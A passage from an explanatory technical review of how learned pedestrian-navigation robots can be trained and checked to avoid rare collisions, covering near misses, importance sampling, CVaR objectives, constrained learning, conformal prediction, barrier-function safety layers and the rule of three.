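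The collision rate also depended on how far ahead the dangerous positions were. It was 11.2 per cent with positions only one step ahead, about the same as with none, but fell to 5.8 per cent with positions three steps ahead. Using all four steps gave the best result. A network that learns to recognise danger only at the last moment probably leaves the robot too little time to avoid it.

This is a larger improvement than Wang and colleagues got from real simulated failures, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The result also shows that a robot can learn something about collisions without having any. But the invented points mark only where a collision would happen, not how fast the robot would be moving, who would be hurt, or how the pedestrian would have reacted.

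### Near misses as substitutes

Near misses are real events that happen far more often than collisions, and they can be recorded without anyone getting hurt. They can also show how to escape a dangerous situation, which a crash can't. In their lift simulations, Kim and colleagues classified a moment as risky if the robot was less than 0.8 metres from a person. In one layout, 5,467 moments were risky, or 8 per cent of the total.

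Near misses can make estimates of the collision rate much more precise. Suppose a robot has one collision and 100 near misses in 10,000 trips. If there were reliably one collision for every 100 near misses, engineers could estimate the collision rate from near misses with about a tenth of the error they would get from counting collisions alone.

However, the share of near misses that become collisions depends on how the robot drives. In an invented example, one robot creeps past people in a queue, often 20 centimetres from them. It has a near miss on one trip in ten but a collision on only one in 100,000. A second robot speeds past blind doorways. It has a near miss on one trip in 1,000 but hits someone on one in 10,000. Training to minimise near misses would favour the second robot's driving, although that robot hits people ten times as often.

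Measuring time to contact instead of distance helps with part of this. A robot half a metre from someone and approaching at 0.1 metres per second would touch them after five seconds. A robot and a pedestrian 1.5 metres apart, approaching each other at a combined 3 metres per second, would collide after half a second. The first encounter looks more dangerous when judged by distance, but time to contact correctly ranks the second as worse. Neither measure registers the risk at a blind doorway until somebody comes out of it, so if nobody does, no near miss is recorded.

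A near miss also doesn't show who prevented the collision. People often step aside for delivery robots, and a policy that copies the robot's actions from such a recording will learn to keep driving. The recording is useful as an example of danger, but the policy shouldn't imitate the robot's actions in it. Engineers therefore have to check whether the robot or the pedestrian avoided the collision.

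They also have to decide how many near misses are as bad as one collision. Liu and colleagues' scoring system for evaluating their robot deducts 0.25 points for a collision and up to 0.1 points for each time step the robot spends within 20 centimetres of a person. Three time steps spent almost touching someone therefore lose more points than a collision. Such a penalty may teach the robot to keep a polite distance, but it can also hide the difference between an uncomfortable encounter and an injury.

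### Erratic simulated pedestrians

A simulation can also produce dangerous encounters as they unfold, so that the robot experiences the consequences of its own reactions. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, did this by making pedestrians increasingly erratic. They began with ORCA, a common rule under which simulated pedestrians walk towards their goals while avoiding one another. They then mixed in random movement:

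velocity = (1 − ρ) × ORCA velocity + ρ × random velocity.

A pedestrian with a ρ of 0 walks normally, while at a ρ of 0.5 the random and sensible parts have equal weight. Pohland and colleagues gave each pedestrian a random ρ up to a maximum, which they raised from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 every 2,000 training trips. They raised it gradually because the robot had trouble learning anything if the pedestrians were erratic from the start.

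They made three versions of SARL, the navigation method also used as the comparison for FAPL. The first only added the erratic pedestrians. The second also gave the robot an estimate of each pedestrian's ρ, based on how they had moved so far. The third also changed the reward function so that the robot lost points for coming within 0.2 + ρ metres of someone. It could pass a predictable person, with a ρ of 0, at 20 centimetres without a penalty, but had to stay 70 centimetres from someone with a ρ of 0.5.

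For the main test, Pohland and colleagues used 100 scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians who followed three rules, two of which had not appeared in training. No pedestrian moved at random, so the robot could not succeed just by recognising the noise it had trained on.

| Version | Total collisions | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 153 | 26 |
| Erratic pedestrians in training | 39 | 13 |
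| Plus estimates of unpredictability | 84 | 20 |
| Plus adjustable distance | 28 | 11 |

Training with erratic pedestrians by itself prevented 114 of the original 153 collisions, even though real people don't walk like that. This is good evidence that adding danger to the training data can help with unfamiliar behaviour, at least in simulation. But this version seemed too cautious around everyone, and it took longer than the original on the hardest tenth of trips. The final version was faster on those trips because it could reserve the extra distance for people who moved unpredictably.

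The second version did worse than the first although it had more information. Pohland and colleagues suggest that it learned accidental patterns in how ρ related to the artificial noise, and that these did not hold for other pedestrians. Collisions fell again in the third version, where the reward function guided how the robot used the estimate. This explanation is plausible, but the total count exaggerates the differences because one bad trip can include many collisions. The share of trips with a collision was 13 per cent for the first version, 20 per cent for the second and 11 per cent for the third. Each version was tested on only 100 trips, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

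A second experiment gives better evidence for the new reward function. As Pohland and colleagues made the test pedestrians more erratic over 500 trials, the final version's success rate held up, while every other version's dropped considerably. Requiring a larger fixed distance from everybody didn't work as well, because the robot often ran out of time.

The final version also ran on a small real robot with a forward-facing camera. It stayed farther than the original did from people who stood still or stopped, although the simulated pedestrians in training never did either. Pohland and colleagues did not test more haphazard walking, because the camera had a narrow view and the robot processed its images slowly. They also note that keeping a distance works poorly in a tight space, where a robot might do better to slow down.

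Later studies have made simulated people difficult in other ways. In Kim and colleagues' lift simulations, people are uncooperative and mainly avoid one another, the walls and the robot. Park and colleagues simulated people who ignore the robot, and tested it in unfamiliar conditions by making the crowds denser and adding people who stood in the way, walked in groups or moved at extreme speeds. Their standard robot's success rate fell from 76.2 to 54.0 per cent, so unfamiliar crowds were evidently still a problem in 2026. Any of these simulated crowds may not closely resemble real pedestrians, which matters most when engineers use them to verify a robot's safety.

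### Oversampling and importance sampling

Pohland and colleagues wanted their robot to become more careful, so they didn't need to know how often people behave erratically. Engineers who want to preserve the true average have to correct for the extra danger, and the standard method is importance sampling.

Let p be the real probability of an event, q its probability in the simulation and X the resulting score. The true average is the sum of p × X over all possible events. Since

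p × X = q × (p / q) × X,

engineers can sample events with probability q and multiply each score by the weight p / q. An event that happens 100 times too often in the simulation then counts for a hundredth as much.

Suppose a child runs out of a doorway on one trip in 1,000, and the delivery robot hits the child in one in ten of these encounters, so it has a collision on one trip in 10,000. (The numbers are invented.) As before, a safe delivery scores +1 and a collision −1,000. The engineers make a child run out on one simulated trip in ten, so 1,000 simulated trips contain about 100 encounters.

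| Event | Trips | Score | Weight | Total after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs out | 900 | +1 | 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11 | +999 |
| A child runs out and the robot stops | 90 | +1 | 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 | +0.9 |
| A child runs out and the robot hits them | 10 | −1,000 | 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 | −100 |

The weighted scores add up to 899.9, or 0.8999 per trip, which is the true expected value. Without the weights, the average would be −9.01. A robot that stayed at its charging station and scored 0 would then look much better than one that made deliveries.

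The simulation contains ten collisions, whereas 1,000 ordinary trips would probably contain none. The robot therefore needs 10,000 trips instead of a million to reach the 100 collisions required for a typical error of 10 per cent. Importance sampling makes the estimate more precise, but the corrected average gives collisions no more influence than they had before, so the estimate will still be wrong if the penalty is too low.

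Leaving out the correction gives collisions more influence. In this example, it has the same effect as multiplying the weight of every encounter with a running child, relative to an ordinary trip, by about 100. Engineers may want this, but it is another way of choosing how much a collision matters, and they could make that choice without noticing.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, let the algorithm choose how often to simulate the rare event. It starts with a probability of one half and adjusts this according to how much of the expected value comes from the rare event. In the doorway example, the encounters contribute about −0.099 points per trip and all other trips about +0.999. Ignoring the signs, the encounters supply

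0.099 / (0.099 + 0.999) ≈ 9 per cent,

so the algorithm would make a child run out on about 9 per cent of trips.

They tried this on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and a failure could disconnect part of the network. The algorithm raised the failure rate until each link failed about every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the estimate from standard learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

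Frank and colleagues assume that rare events happen independently of what the agent does. For a pavement robot, a child running out of a doorway roughly fits this assumption, but a collision does not, because it depends on the robot's speed. Engineers should therefore oversample children running out and let the robot's behaviour determine whether there is a collision. The method also only evaluates a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights to train a policy, but for moving computing services between servers that may fail. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) use importance sampling to test a finished system by estimating how often it fails.

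A more serious problem is that the correction requires the real probability of the event. If children run out on one trip in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the weight in the table and the estimated loss from collisions are both ten times too small. Frank and colleagues expect that learning such probabilities from data may be difficult in practice. For pavement robots, no public record shows how often children run out of doorways.

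### When the correction becomes unstable

Importance sampling works well in the doorway example because the dangerous events have small weights. It becomes unstable if something important happens less often in the simulation than in reality. Suppose the engineers add so many children that cyclists, who really cross the robot's path on one trip in 1,000, appear on only one simulated trip in 100,000. Each cyclist then has a weight of 100. Most simulations would contain no cyclist and so would not measure the danger, but a single collision with one would count as −100,000 points. Weighting can't correct for cyclists who never appear in the simulation.

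Long trips are also a problem. If the simulation changes the probabilities at every step, a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. On a one-minute trip with 600 decisions, a weight of 1.01 at every step would give the trip a weight of about 390, while 0.99 would give about 0.002. Tiny changes to each step can therefore let a few trips dominate the average.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) describes importance sampling as prone to large variance from rare events. One partial remedy is to give each reward only the weights up to that point, since later decisions can't affect it. Frank and colleagues avoid some of the variance by assuming that normal and rare situations have separate descriptions in the network. Engineers can also change only a few events per trip, such as whether a child runs out.

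### A memory for surprising moments

Even if engineers add enough collisions, a network can later forget them. Park and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the robot a separate memory, which they present as a way to retain rare and harmful failures such as collisions with people. After each batch of training trips, they calculate how much better or worse each step turned out than the critic predicted, and store the 5 per cent of steps where the prediction was furthest off.

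For each of these events, the memory stores the robot's internal state and action from six steps earlier, and a score between −1 and +1 for the outcome. The earlier moment is more useful because the robot can no longer avoid a collision once it is happening. While driving, the robot finds the five stored moments most similar to its current situation and feeds a weighted average of them into its network. This could warn the robot when similar situations have ended badly before.

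In crowds like those in training, the robot with this memory succeeded on 81.3 per cent of trips, compared with 76.2 per cent for the standard robot. But it averaged 3.33 collisions with people, up from 2.67, although the method was meant to make it better at avoiding them. When Park and colleagues trained the robot with the memory and then disconnected the memory, the robot kept much of the gain in success, at 79.6 per cent, and averaged 3.12 collisions.

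The reward function may explain this. A successful trip earns 2.5 points and a collision subtracts 0.1, so a robot that unexpectedly fails to arrive causes a much larger surprise than one that bumps into someone and continues. Unless a collision also prevents the robot from earning the bonus for success, the memory probably contains mostly unexpected arrivals and failures to arrive. Park and colleagues don't report what it contained, so this is only a guess. But we can't expect a method that selects events by their effect on the reward to preserve collisions that carry only a small penalty.

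The memory may not keep collisions for long either. It holds 512 events and discards the oldest first. Since 5 per cent of each batch goes in, any batch of more than 10,240 steps would replace the entire memory. A collision that happens once in many batches would then disappear almost as quickly as it does from ordinary training. Lipton and colleagues avoided this with their permanent record of dangerous moments.

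Park and colleagues let the robot fill its memory during the test in unfamiliar crowds, without further training. Successful outcomes scored +1 and critical failures, including collisions with people, scored −1. The success rate rose from 54.0 per cent for the standard robot to 60.0 per cent, and collisions fell slightly, from 3.32 to 3.24. The version without the new memories had 3.64 collisions, so recording failures with an explicit label may have helped. But Park and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, and a difference of 0.08 from the standard robot is too small to show that the method is safer.

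One version of the robot, which searched its memory using only what it had observed about nearby people, did have clearly fewer collisions. In familiar crowds, it had 2.24 collisions, 0.43 fewer than the standard robot, but its success rate was 2.4 percentage points lower, at 73.7 per cent. If the collision figures are averages per trip, the reduction in collisions adds about 0.04 points to the reward and the lower success rate removes about 0.06, so this version was worse by the measure used to train it.

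## Can training objectives and safety layers make rare collisions count?

A better memory can't correct a reward function that gives collisions little weight, like the one Park and colleagues used. But engineers can change the quantity that training optimises, so that the worst trips count for more than they do in an average. They can also add a safety layer, a component outside the learned policy that changes or blocks commands it classifies as unsafe.

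### The worst 5 per cent of trips

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst share of cases. Brown and colleagues applied it to possible reward functions, but it can also be applied to trips. If X is the cost of a trip and s is the worst share, then

CVaR = the minimum over z of [z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / s].

At the minimum, z is the cost at which the worst share of trips begins. The second term adds the average amount by which the costs of those trips exceed z.

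Suppose a collision has a cost of 100 points and happens on one trip in 10,000, and all other trips have a cost of zero. The mean cost is 0.01. The worst 5 per cent of trips include all the collisions and many trips with zero cost, so z is 0 and the CVaR is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

This can change which robot training selects. In the delivery example with a penalty of 100 points, the fast robot averaged 0.9899 over all trips, more than the careful robot, which scored 0.98 on every trip. Over its worst 5 per cent of trips, the fast robot averages only 0.798, so training on that measure would select the careful robot, which still scores 0.98.

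But suppose the careful robot is delayed on only one trip in 20, when it waits at a crowded doorway and loses 0.4 points. Its average is still 0.98, but the waits now make up its entire worst 5 per cent, where it scores 0.6. The fast robot wins again, because CVaR multiplies the weight of the waits by 20 as well. CVaR makes rare collisions count for more relative to small everyday gains, but not relative to other rare losses.

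The factor of 20 is also the most that this tail share allows. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses an equivalent definition of CVaR as a reweighted average in which no outcome's weight can rise by a factor of more than 1/s, where s is the tail share. A tail share of 1 per cent allows a factor of 100. To give a collision 10,000 times its usual weight, engineers would have to set the share to 0.01 per cent, the frequency of the collisions. The CVaR is then 100, but it would also be 100 for a robot that hit someone on one trip in 1,000, so training on this measure alone would not favour the safer robot.

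### When the tail contains no collision

Training has to estimate the tail from a sample of trips. In 1,000 trips, the chance of no collision is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. Without a collision, the worst 50 trips will usually be the slowest ones, and a robot that trains on them learns to hurry, perhaps by waiting less at doorways. If the sample contains a collision, it adds 100 / 50 = 2 points to the estimated CVaR, ten times its true contribution of 0.2. Relative to its size, the estimate is as noisy as the ordinary average, because dividing by s scales the signal and the noise equally, as raising the penalty by hand does.

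CVaR is therefore useful when collisions are already in the data but small everyday gains outweigh them. It can't make up for collisions that are missing from the data, and if the cost function assigns 100 points to both a brushed sleeve and a broken hip, CVaR treats them as equally bad.

In imitation learning, the largest training errors may have little to do with danger. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, trained a simulated car to predict an expert's path and updated the network only on the samples with the largest errors. The rare events they targeted were curves and overtaking on a motorway where most driving is straight. Their car drove for over ten hours on simulated test tracks without a collision. But the error measures how far the predicted path is from the expert's, so a collision the expert never had can't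 be among the samples with the largest errors.

A tail objective also depends on the reward function that ranks the trips. Ni and Lai study CVaR with a reward function learned from people's comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped. They prove an upper limit on regret, the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best possible policy. If s is the fraction of trips in the tail, the main part of the limit from ordinary uncertainty grows with 1/√s and the part from flipped labels with 1/s, so moving from the full average to the worst 5 per cent multiplies them by about 4.5 and 20. Their method gives less weight to comparisons where the current estimate is uncertain, and in a small test problem it had roughly 40 to 50 per cent less regret than an unweighted version. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the engineers already know. Both parts of the limit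 also grow as the curve that converts reward gaps into choices gets flatter. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope at a gap of 10 points is about 0.000045, which multiplies the main terms by about 22,000, so the result offers little assurance about very severe collisions. A flawed reward can also put the wrong trips in the tail. If the learned function gives −2 to a collision and −3 to a long wait, the worst 5 per cent may consist entirely of waits, and training will make the robot wait less.

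### A cap instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning handles collisions separately from the reward. Engineers define a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and set a cap on the expected cost. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that stays within the cap. Choosing a limit, such as hitting someone on no more than one trip in 100,000, may be easier than deciding how many points to subtract for a collision.

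Many algorithms handle the cap by turning it back into a penalty. The policy maximises

reward − λ × cost,

and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost in the batch − d)).

The setting η controls the size of the adjustment. λ acts as an automatically tuned penalty for each collision. It rises if the robot collides more often than the cap allows. Once the robot is below the cap, λ falls and the robot can drive faster again. If λ settles at 1,000, the engineers' choice of cap has in effect set a penalty of 1,000 points per collision.

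Tuning the penalty λ relies on the same sparse evidence as the rest of training. Suppose the cap is one collision in 100,000 trips and the robot currently has one in 10,000, ten times the cap. If each batch has 256 trips, the robot hits no one in about 39 batches out of 40, so the measured cost is below the cap and λ falls slightly. In the remaining batch, λ rises by about 390 times as much. On average, λ rises, as it should. But by the time the robot meets its cap, only about one batch in 390 contains a collision, and λ keeps falling in between.

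A trained policy may also exceed its cap or still collide often. In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) compare methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier like λ, had a collision rate of 51.7 per cent in 60 test episodes, and CPO, another constrained method, had 43.3 per cent. A controller with a hand-written safety rule had 5 per cent in 20 episodes. This was a supplementary test of their own approach, so it is weak evidence against constrained learning in general.

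### Conformal prediction

Engineers can base the robot's penalty on where pedestrians might be in the next second or so, instead of waiting for collisions. To do this, they need to measure how wrong the robot's predictions tend to be. They can use conformal prediction, which doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

Take a program that predicts where each pedestrian will be one second from now. The engineers run it on n calibration cases that it did not train on, and measure the distance between each predicted and actual position. They sort the n errors and, for an error level α, take the one with rank

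(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

This error becomes the radius of a circle around each new prediction. With 99 cases and an error level of 10 per cent, the radius is the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the 90th smallest at most 10 per cent of the time.

For an error level of 1 in 10,000, the rule needs at least 9,999 cases. With fewer, the required rank is higher than n, so no recorded error is large enough. With exactly 9,999, the radius is the largest error in the set, so one strange recording can determine it. Also, 10,000 video frames of the same few people do not provide 10,000 independent cases.

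The guarantee also holds on average across pedestrians, not for each kind. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is a running child, a circle that contains 99.9 per cent of pedestrians could miss every running child. And a 10 per cent error level applies to each prediction, and a single trip involves a great many.

When the crowd changes, the errors measured during calibration may no longer represent the robot's current prediction errors, so adaptive versions adjust the radius while the robot drives. With an error level of 10 per cent, the radius grows by 0.9 units after each miss and shrinks by 0.1 after each success, so it stays steady on average when one prediction in ten misses. At an error level of 1 in 10,000, each success shrinks the radius by only 0.0001 units, so the radius would barely adjust to a new crowd until a pedestrian had walked outside the circle.

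### CVaR and conformal prediction in one robot

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) combined these methods and replaced the circles with ellipses, because prediction errors were often much larger in one direction than in others. A circle wide enough for the largest errors also blocks space to the sides that the robot could safely use. Their program learns the shape of each ellipse from past errors and adjusts its size with the adaptive method, aiming for an error level of 10 per cent.

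At each step, the simulated robot receives a penalty of up to 3 points for colliding with someone, nearly touching them, or coming too close to the ellipses that mark where people may soon be. Li and colleagues add up the penalties for each trip and average the totals from the worst 5 per cent of recent trips. If this average, the CVaR, is above 8 points, the multiplier λ tends to rise. The CVaR affects training only through λ, and the policy still learns from the penalties on all its trips. Bad results on the worst trips therefore make the robot more cautious in general, rather than teaching it to focus on those trips.

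Li and colleagues placed the robot among 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre area and ran 250 trips with each of five random seeds. They tested it in crowds like those in training, and also with people who crossed its route in a fast stream, merged into a narrow space or suddenly sped up. The table shows the percentage of trips that ended in a collision. CrowdNav++ and GenSafeNav are earlier learned methods, and GenSafeNav uses constrained learning with adaptive circles.

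| Crowd | CrowdNav++ | GenSafeNav | Circles and CVaR | Ellipses and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 12.4 | 2.7 | not reported | 2.2 |
| Crossing | 39.4 | 26.8 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Merging | 35.1 | 19.9 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Speeding up | 45.8 | 30.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

In familiar crowds, the last method had 28 collisions in 1,250 trips and GenSafeNav had 34, a difference that could be chance. The gains in unfamiliar crowds are larger. GenSafeNav and the version with circles describe uncertainty in the same way, so the difference between them suggests that the CVaR training adds about 5 percentage points when people merge or speed up, but only 1.3 when they cross. The ellipses matter most in the crossing crowd.

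Collisions were common enough here to affect CVaR. Even in familiar crowds, 2.2 per cent of test trips ended in one, so collisions could make up nearly half of the worst 5 per cent. But the target doesn't directly limit collisions. A collision adds at most 3 points to a trip's cost, so even if every trip in the worst 5 per cent ended in one, the robot could still meet the target of 8 by otherwise keeping clear of people. The hand-written reward separately deducts 20 points for a collision, and this penalty probably still accounts for much of the robot's collision avoidance.

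The robot also collided less without staying farther from people. In familiar crowds, it intruded on their space 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for GenSafeNav. Li and colleagues attribute this to an objective that prioritises preventing collisions.

The regions were least reliable in unfamiliar crowds, where the robot most needed them. The ellipses should have contained 90 per cent of actual positions, but in the crossing crowd they contained 81 per cent one step ahead and 79 per cent two steps ahead. The circles did worse, at 77 and 73 per cent, although they were on average two and a half times as large. At one moment in the crossing crowd, the circles contained only 52 per cent of people and the ellipses 74 per cent.

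A 17-second trip among 20 people can involve about 2,700 predictions if the robot makes two predictions per person four times a second. Even at an error level of 1 in 10,000, somebody would leave their predicted region about once every four trips. Most of these errors would be harmless, but the error level isn't a collision rate.

### How a barrier function works

The methods so far change what the policy learns. A barrier function checks each command after the policy has chosen it. Engineers first define a margin h that is zero when the robot touches a pedestrian and positive before that. A common choice is

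h = distance² − (robot's radius + pedestrian's radius)²,

where the distance runs from the centre of one to the centre of the other. They then limit how quickly the margin may shrink from one step to the next:

next h ≥ (1 − γ) × current h.

If γ is 0.2, the robot can use at most a fifth of its remaining margin in each step. As long as some available command satisfies this rule, the margin never falls below zero. The safety layer passes on the policy's command unchanged if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise calculates the closest command that does.

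Suppose the robot and a pedestrian each have a radius of 30 centimetres and their centres are 1 metre apart. The margin is 1² − 0.6² = 0.64, and after the next step it must be at least 80% of that, or 0.512, which means a distance of at least 93.4 centimetres. If a step takes a tenth of a second, they can approach each other at up to 0.66 metres per second. At a distance of 70 centimetres, the limit falls to 0.19 metres per second. The robot can therefore drive at normal speed in the open, and the rule slows it smoothly as it gets close.

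The pedestrian's movement also uses up the margin. If the person in the example is walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 0.74 metres per second to satisfy the rule. If it can't reverse that fast, or someone is standing behind it, no command satisfies the rule, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Adding CVaR to the barrier

The basic rule assumes that the robot knows where the pedestrian will be at the next step. In *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead consider a range of possible positions. They calculate the margin for each position and apply the rule to the average margin across the worst fraction s of positions. This keeps the probability of a collision at the next step at or below s, provided the range of positions is right.

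A small s makes the robot cautious but may leave it with no acceptable command. Wang and colleagues therefore start s near zero at every step and raise it only until some command satisfies the rule. They also enlarge the zone around a pedestrian who is approaching the robot, so the robot reacts earlier. They tested the method in 120 simulated scenarios with five moving obstacles that did not move to avoid the robot.

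| Worst share s | Enlarged zone | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Yes | 91.7% | 5.8% |
| Fixed at 1% | No | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fixed at 1% | Yes | 68.1% | 0.7% |
| Fixed at 99% | No | 57.5% | 10.8% |

The strict version without the enlarged zone had no collisions, but it succeeded in only one of 120 scenarios. In the other 119, it reached a point where no command satisfied the rule, which counted as a failure. A low collision rate therefore means little without the success rate. The enlarged zone helped the strict version because it made the robot turn away while it still had room. The adaptive version reached the goal most often because it accepted more risk when it had no better option, but it collided more often than either strict version. Wang and colleagues assume that the robot measures everyone's current position perfectly.

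*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a newer method from the same group, trains the policy and the safety layer together. The layer can calculate how a small change in the policy's proposal would change the final command, so training can adjust the policy according to what the robot does after the layer's correction. The policy also chooses a risk level and an extra safety distance for each nearby obstacle. The obstacles normally move forwards but sometimes swerve left or right.

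This robot collided on 2.6 per cent of 500 test trips among 20 obstacles. When Wang and colleagues added a similar layer to policies that had trained without one, those policies collided on 31.4 to 36.0 per cent of trips, because they had never learned to avoid places where the layer could not prevent a collision. BarrierNet, which also trains its layer with the policy but does not account for uncertainty about how obstacles will move, collided on 16.2 per cent.

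Part of the improvement may come from a better policy rather than the layer. When the researchers removed the layer but kept the policy's more informative description of the obstacles, the robot collided on 19.6 per cent of trips. With the layer but a fixed risk level and safety distance, it collided on 14.4 per cent. Making only the safety distance adjustable reduced this to 7.6 per cent, so the robot seems to have benefited a good deal from learning when to leave more room. It is unclear how much time this adds, because the paper gives the full method's average trip time as 6.9 seconds in one table and 14.4 seconds in another, with identical collision rates.

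DiffCVaR guarantees that the probability of completing a trip without a collision is at least (1 − r)^K, where r is the total risk allowed at each step and K is the number of steps. In the experiments, r was 0.5. For a 6.9-second trip with ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability is close to zero, and even a tighter version of the formula gives less than one in a million. The robot did far better than that in 500 test trips, and those trips are the evidence for its safety. To guarantee a collision probability of at most one in 10,000 for a one-minute trip, the simple formula would require r to be about one in six million.

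Such a guarantee would also depend on the robot having the right probabilities for unusual movements, which the simulator supplied in this experiment. The layer relaxes its constraints when no command satisfies them, which is likely to happen in the most dangerous situations.

### Checking possible futures before committing

A barrier function that checks one step ahead can let a robot enter a narrow passage just before someone else does. Every command may be safe at the time, until the robot can only brake or collide. Han and Zhu designed RCSP to account for these outcomes earlier.

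RCSP keeps several simple guesses about how each nearby obstacle might move: it may stand still, continue at a slow, normal or high speed, give way, or push ahead. It gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what the obstacle has just done. It then simulates many possible futures for every available command and scores the command by

average progress − λ × average risk in the worst share of futures.

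Here λ is fixed. If the risk is based on the worst 10 per cent of 100 futures, the ten most dangerous determine it. A safety filter then checks the command with the best score.

Tail weighting can do more in planning than in training. A collision may happen on only one trip in 10,000, but if the robot is already approaching a blind doorway at full speed, it may happen in one future out of 20. The worst 5 per cent of futures would then consist entirely of collisions. Because a collision is not rare in that situation, the limit of 1/s matters much less. However, the planner's simulated futures have to include somebody coming out of the doorway, and none will if it only predicts the movements of obstacles it has already detected. Han and Zhu prove that enough simulated futures give a good estimate of the tail risk, but only according to the planner's own model.

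In 60 simulated trips through narrow passages, RCSP reached the goal every time without a collision. When Han and Zhu replaced CVaR with the average risk and kept the filter, the robot collided once. When they kept CVaR and removed the filter, it collided on 46.7 per cent of trips. The filter therefore made a much larger difference than the choice of CVaR over average risk.

They also added the filter alone to a standard navigation program. Collisions fell from 14 to one in 30 trips, but the average trip lengthened from 18 seconds to 32. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark they had not designed around this problem, RCSP succeeded in 80.0 per cent of trips by the official measure, while two ordinary planners succeeded in 96.7 and 93.3 per cent. They ran all of these tests in simulation. RCSP also needed more than half a second for each decision in the narrow passages, and a robot moving at 1.6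 metres per second covers 86 centimetres in that time.

### Should collision avoidance be learned or enforced?

Glassner and colleagues, who worked at General Motors, argued in 2019 that an analytical module can guarantee safety better than learning can. In their design, a network proposes a path and a separate module approves it, although they didn't build that module. The case for a rule is particularly strong for rare collisions. Engineers don't need collision data to establish that a robot and a child can't occupy the same place. A rule works the first time a situation occurs, and equally well however often that situation appeared in training. The system can't forget it the way the Pong program in Saunders and colleagues' experiment forgot its forbidden move. Engineers can also read the rule, test it separately and keep it when they retrain the policy.

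The best argument for learning is that preventing a collision often starts long before a distance rule applies. A good driver slows down beside a parked van because somebody might be behind it. Engineers could write rules for parked vans, doorways, bus stops and children with footballs, but they would have to think of each situation in advance. A learned policy can pick up such patterns from experience that includes them.

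Fixed rules can also rely on assumptions about other people. ORCA, the rule that Pohland and colleagues used for their simulated pedestrians, assumes that everybody helps to avoid a collision. In Li and colleagues' familiar crowds, a robot that followed ORCA collided on 31.3 per cent of trips, while their learned robot collided on 2.2 per cent. In the *DiffCVaR* experiments, where obstacles did not cooperate, the ORCA robot collided on 47.4 per cent. These results are evidence against using ORCA in such crowds, but not against every fixed rule. The comparisons also somewhat favour the learned policies, because those had trained in the same kind of simulation.

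As a compromise, the policy can learn to avoid situations from which the safety layer's rule can't rescue it, while the rule can still block a bad command. Kim and colleagues' lift robot divided the work in a similar way, combining rules with negative demonstrations. This approach seems the most promising, but the evidence comes mainly from simulations in which the safety layer received accurate information.

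On a street, the safety layer is affected by errors in the cameras and software that detect people. If the robot overestimates its distance from a pedestrian by 20 centimetres, then when their centres are really 70 centimetres apart, the layer calculates with 90 and allows an approach speed of 0.51 metres per second instead of 0.19. It still calculates a clear margin at the moment of contact. If the robot doesn't detect the pedestrian at all, the layer allows whatever the policy proposes.

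Faulty prediction causes similar trouble. A layer that predicts people will walk straight ahead will react late to someone who steps sideways, and a CVaR layer helps only if the movements it considers include that step. These failures are a reason to give the layer its own sensor, so that one missed detection doesn't make both the layer and the learned policy fail. Removing the layer wouldn't remove the blind spots, because a learned policy that uses the same cameras has them too.

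Neither sensor will detect a child completely hidden behind a van. But a robot that has learned to halve its speed beside parked vans needs only a quarter of the distance to stop once the child appears, so the safety layer is much more likely to find a command that avoids a collision.

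## How can anyone tell whether a robot's collision risk is low enough?

A city deciding whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements can't work out from a robot's design how often it will hit someone. The safety layer may miss a pedestrian, and the learned policy may meet a situation that never came up in training. Counting collisions while the robot drives may not reveal the risk either, because if collisions are rare, the count will usually be zero even though the risk isn't.

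### The rule of three

A record without collisions does put an upper limit on the collision rate. If a robot hits someone on a proportion p of its trips, the chance that it completes n trips without a collision is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

After n trips without a collision, the 95 per cent upper limit on the collision rate per trip is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the robot would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all n trips without a collision. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the collision rate p, using the approximations that ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

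| Trips without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

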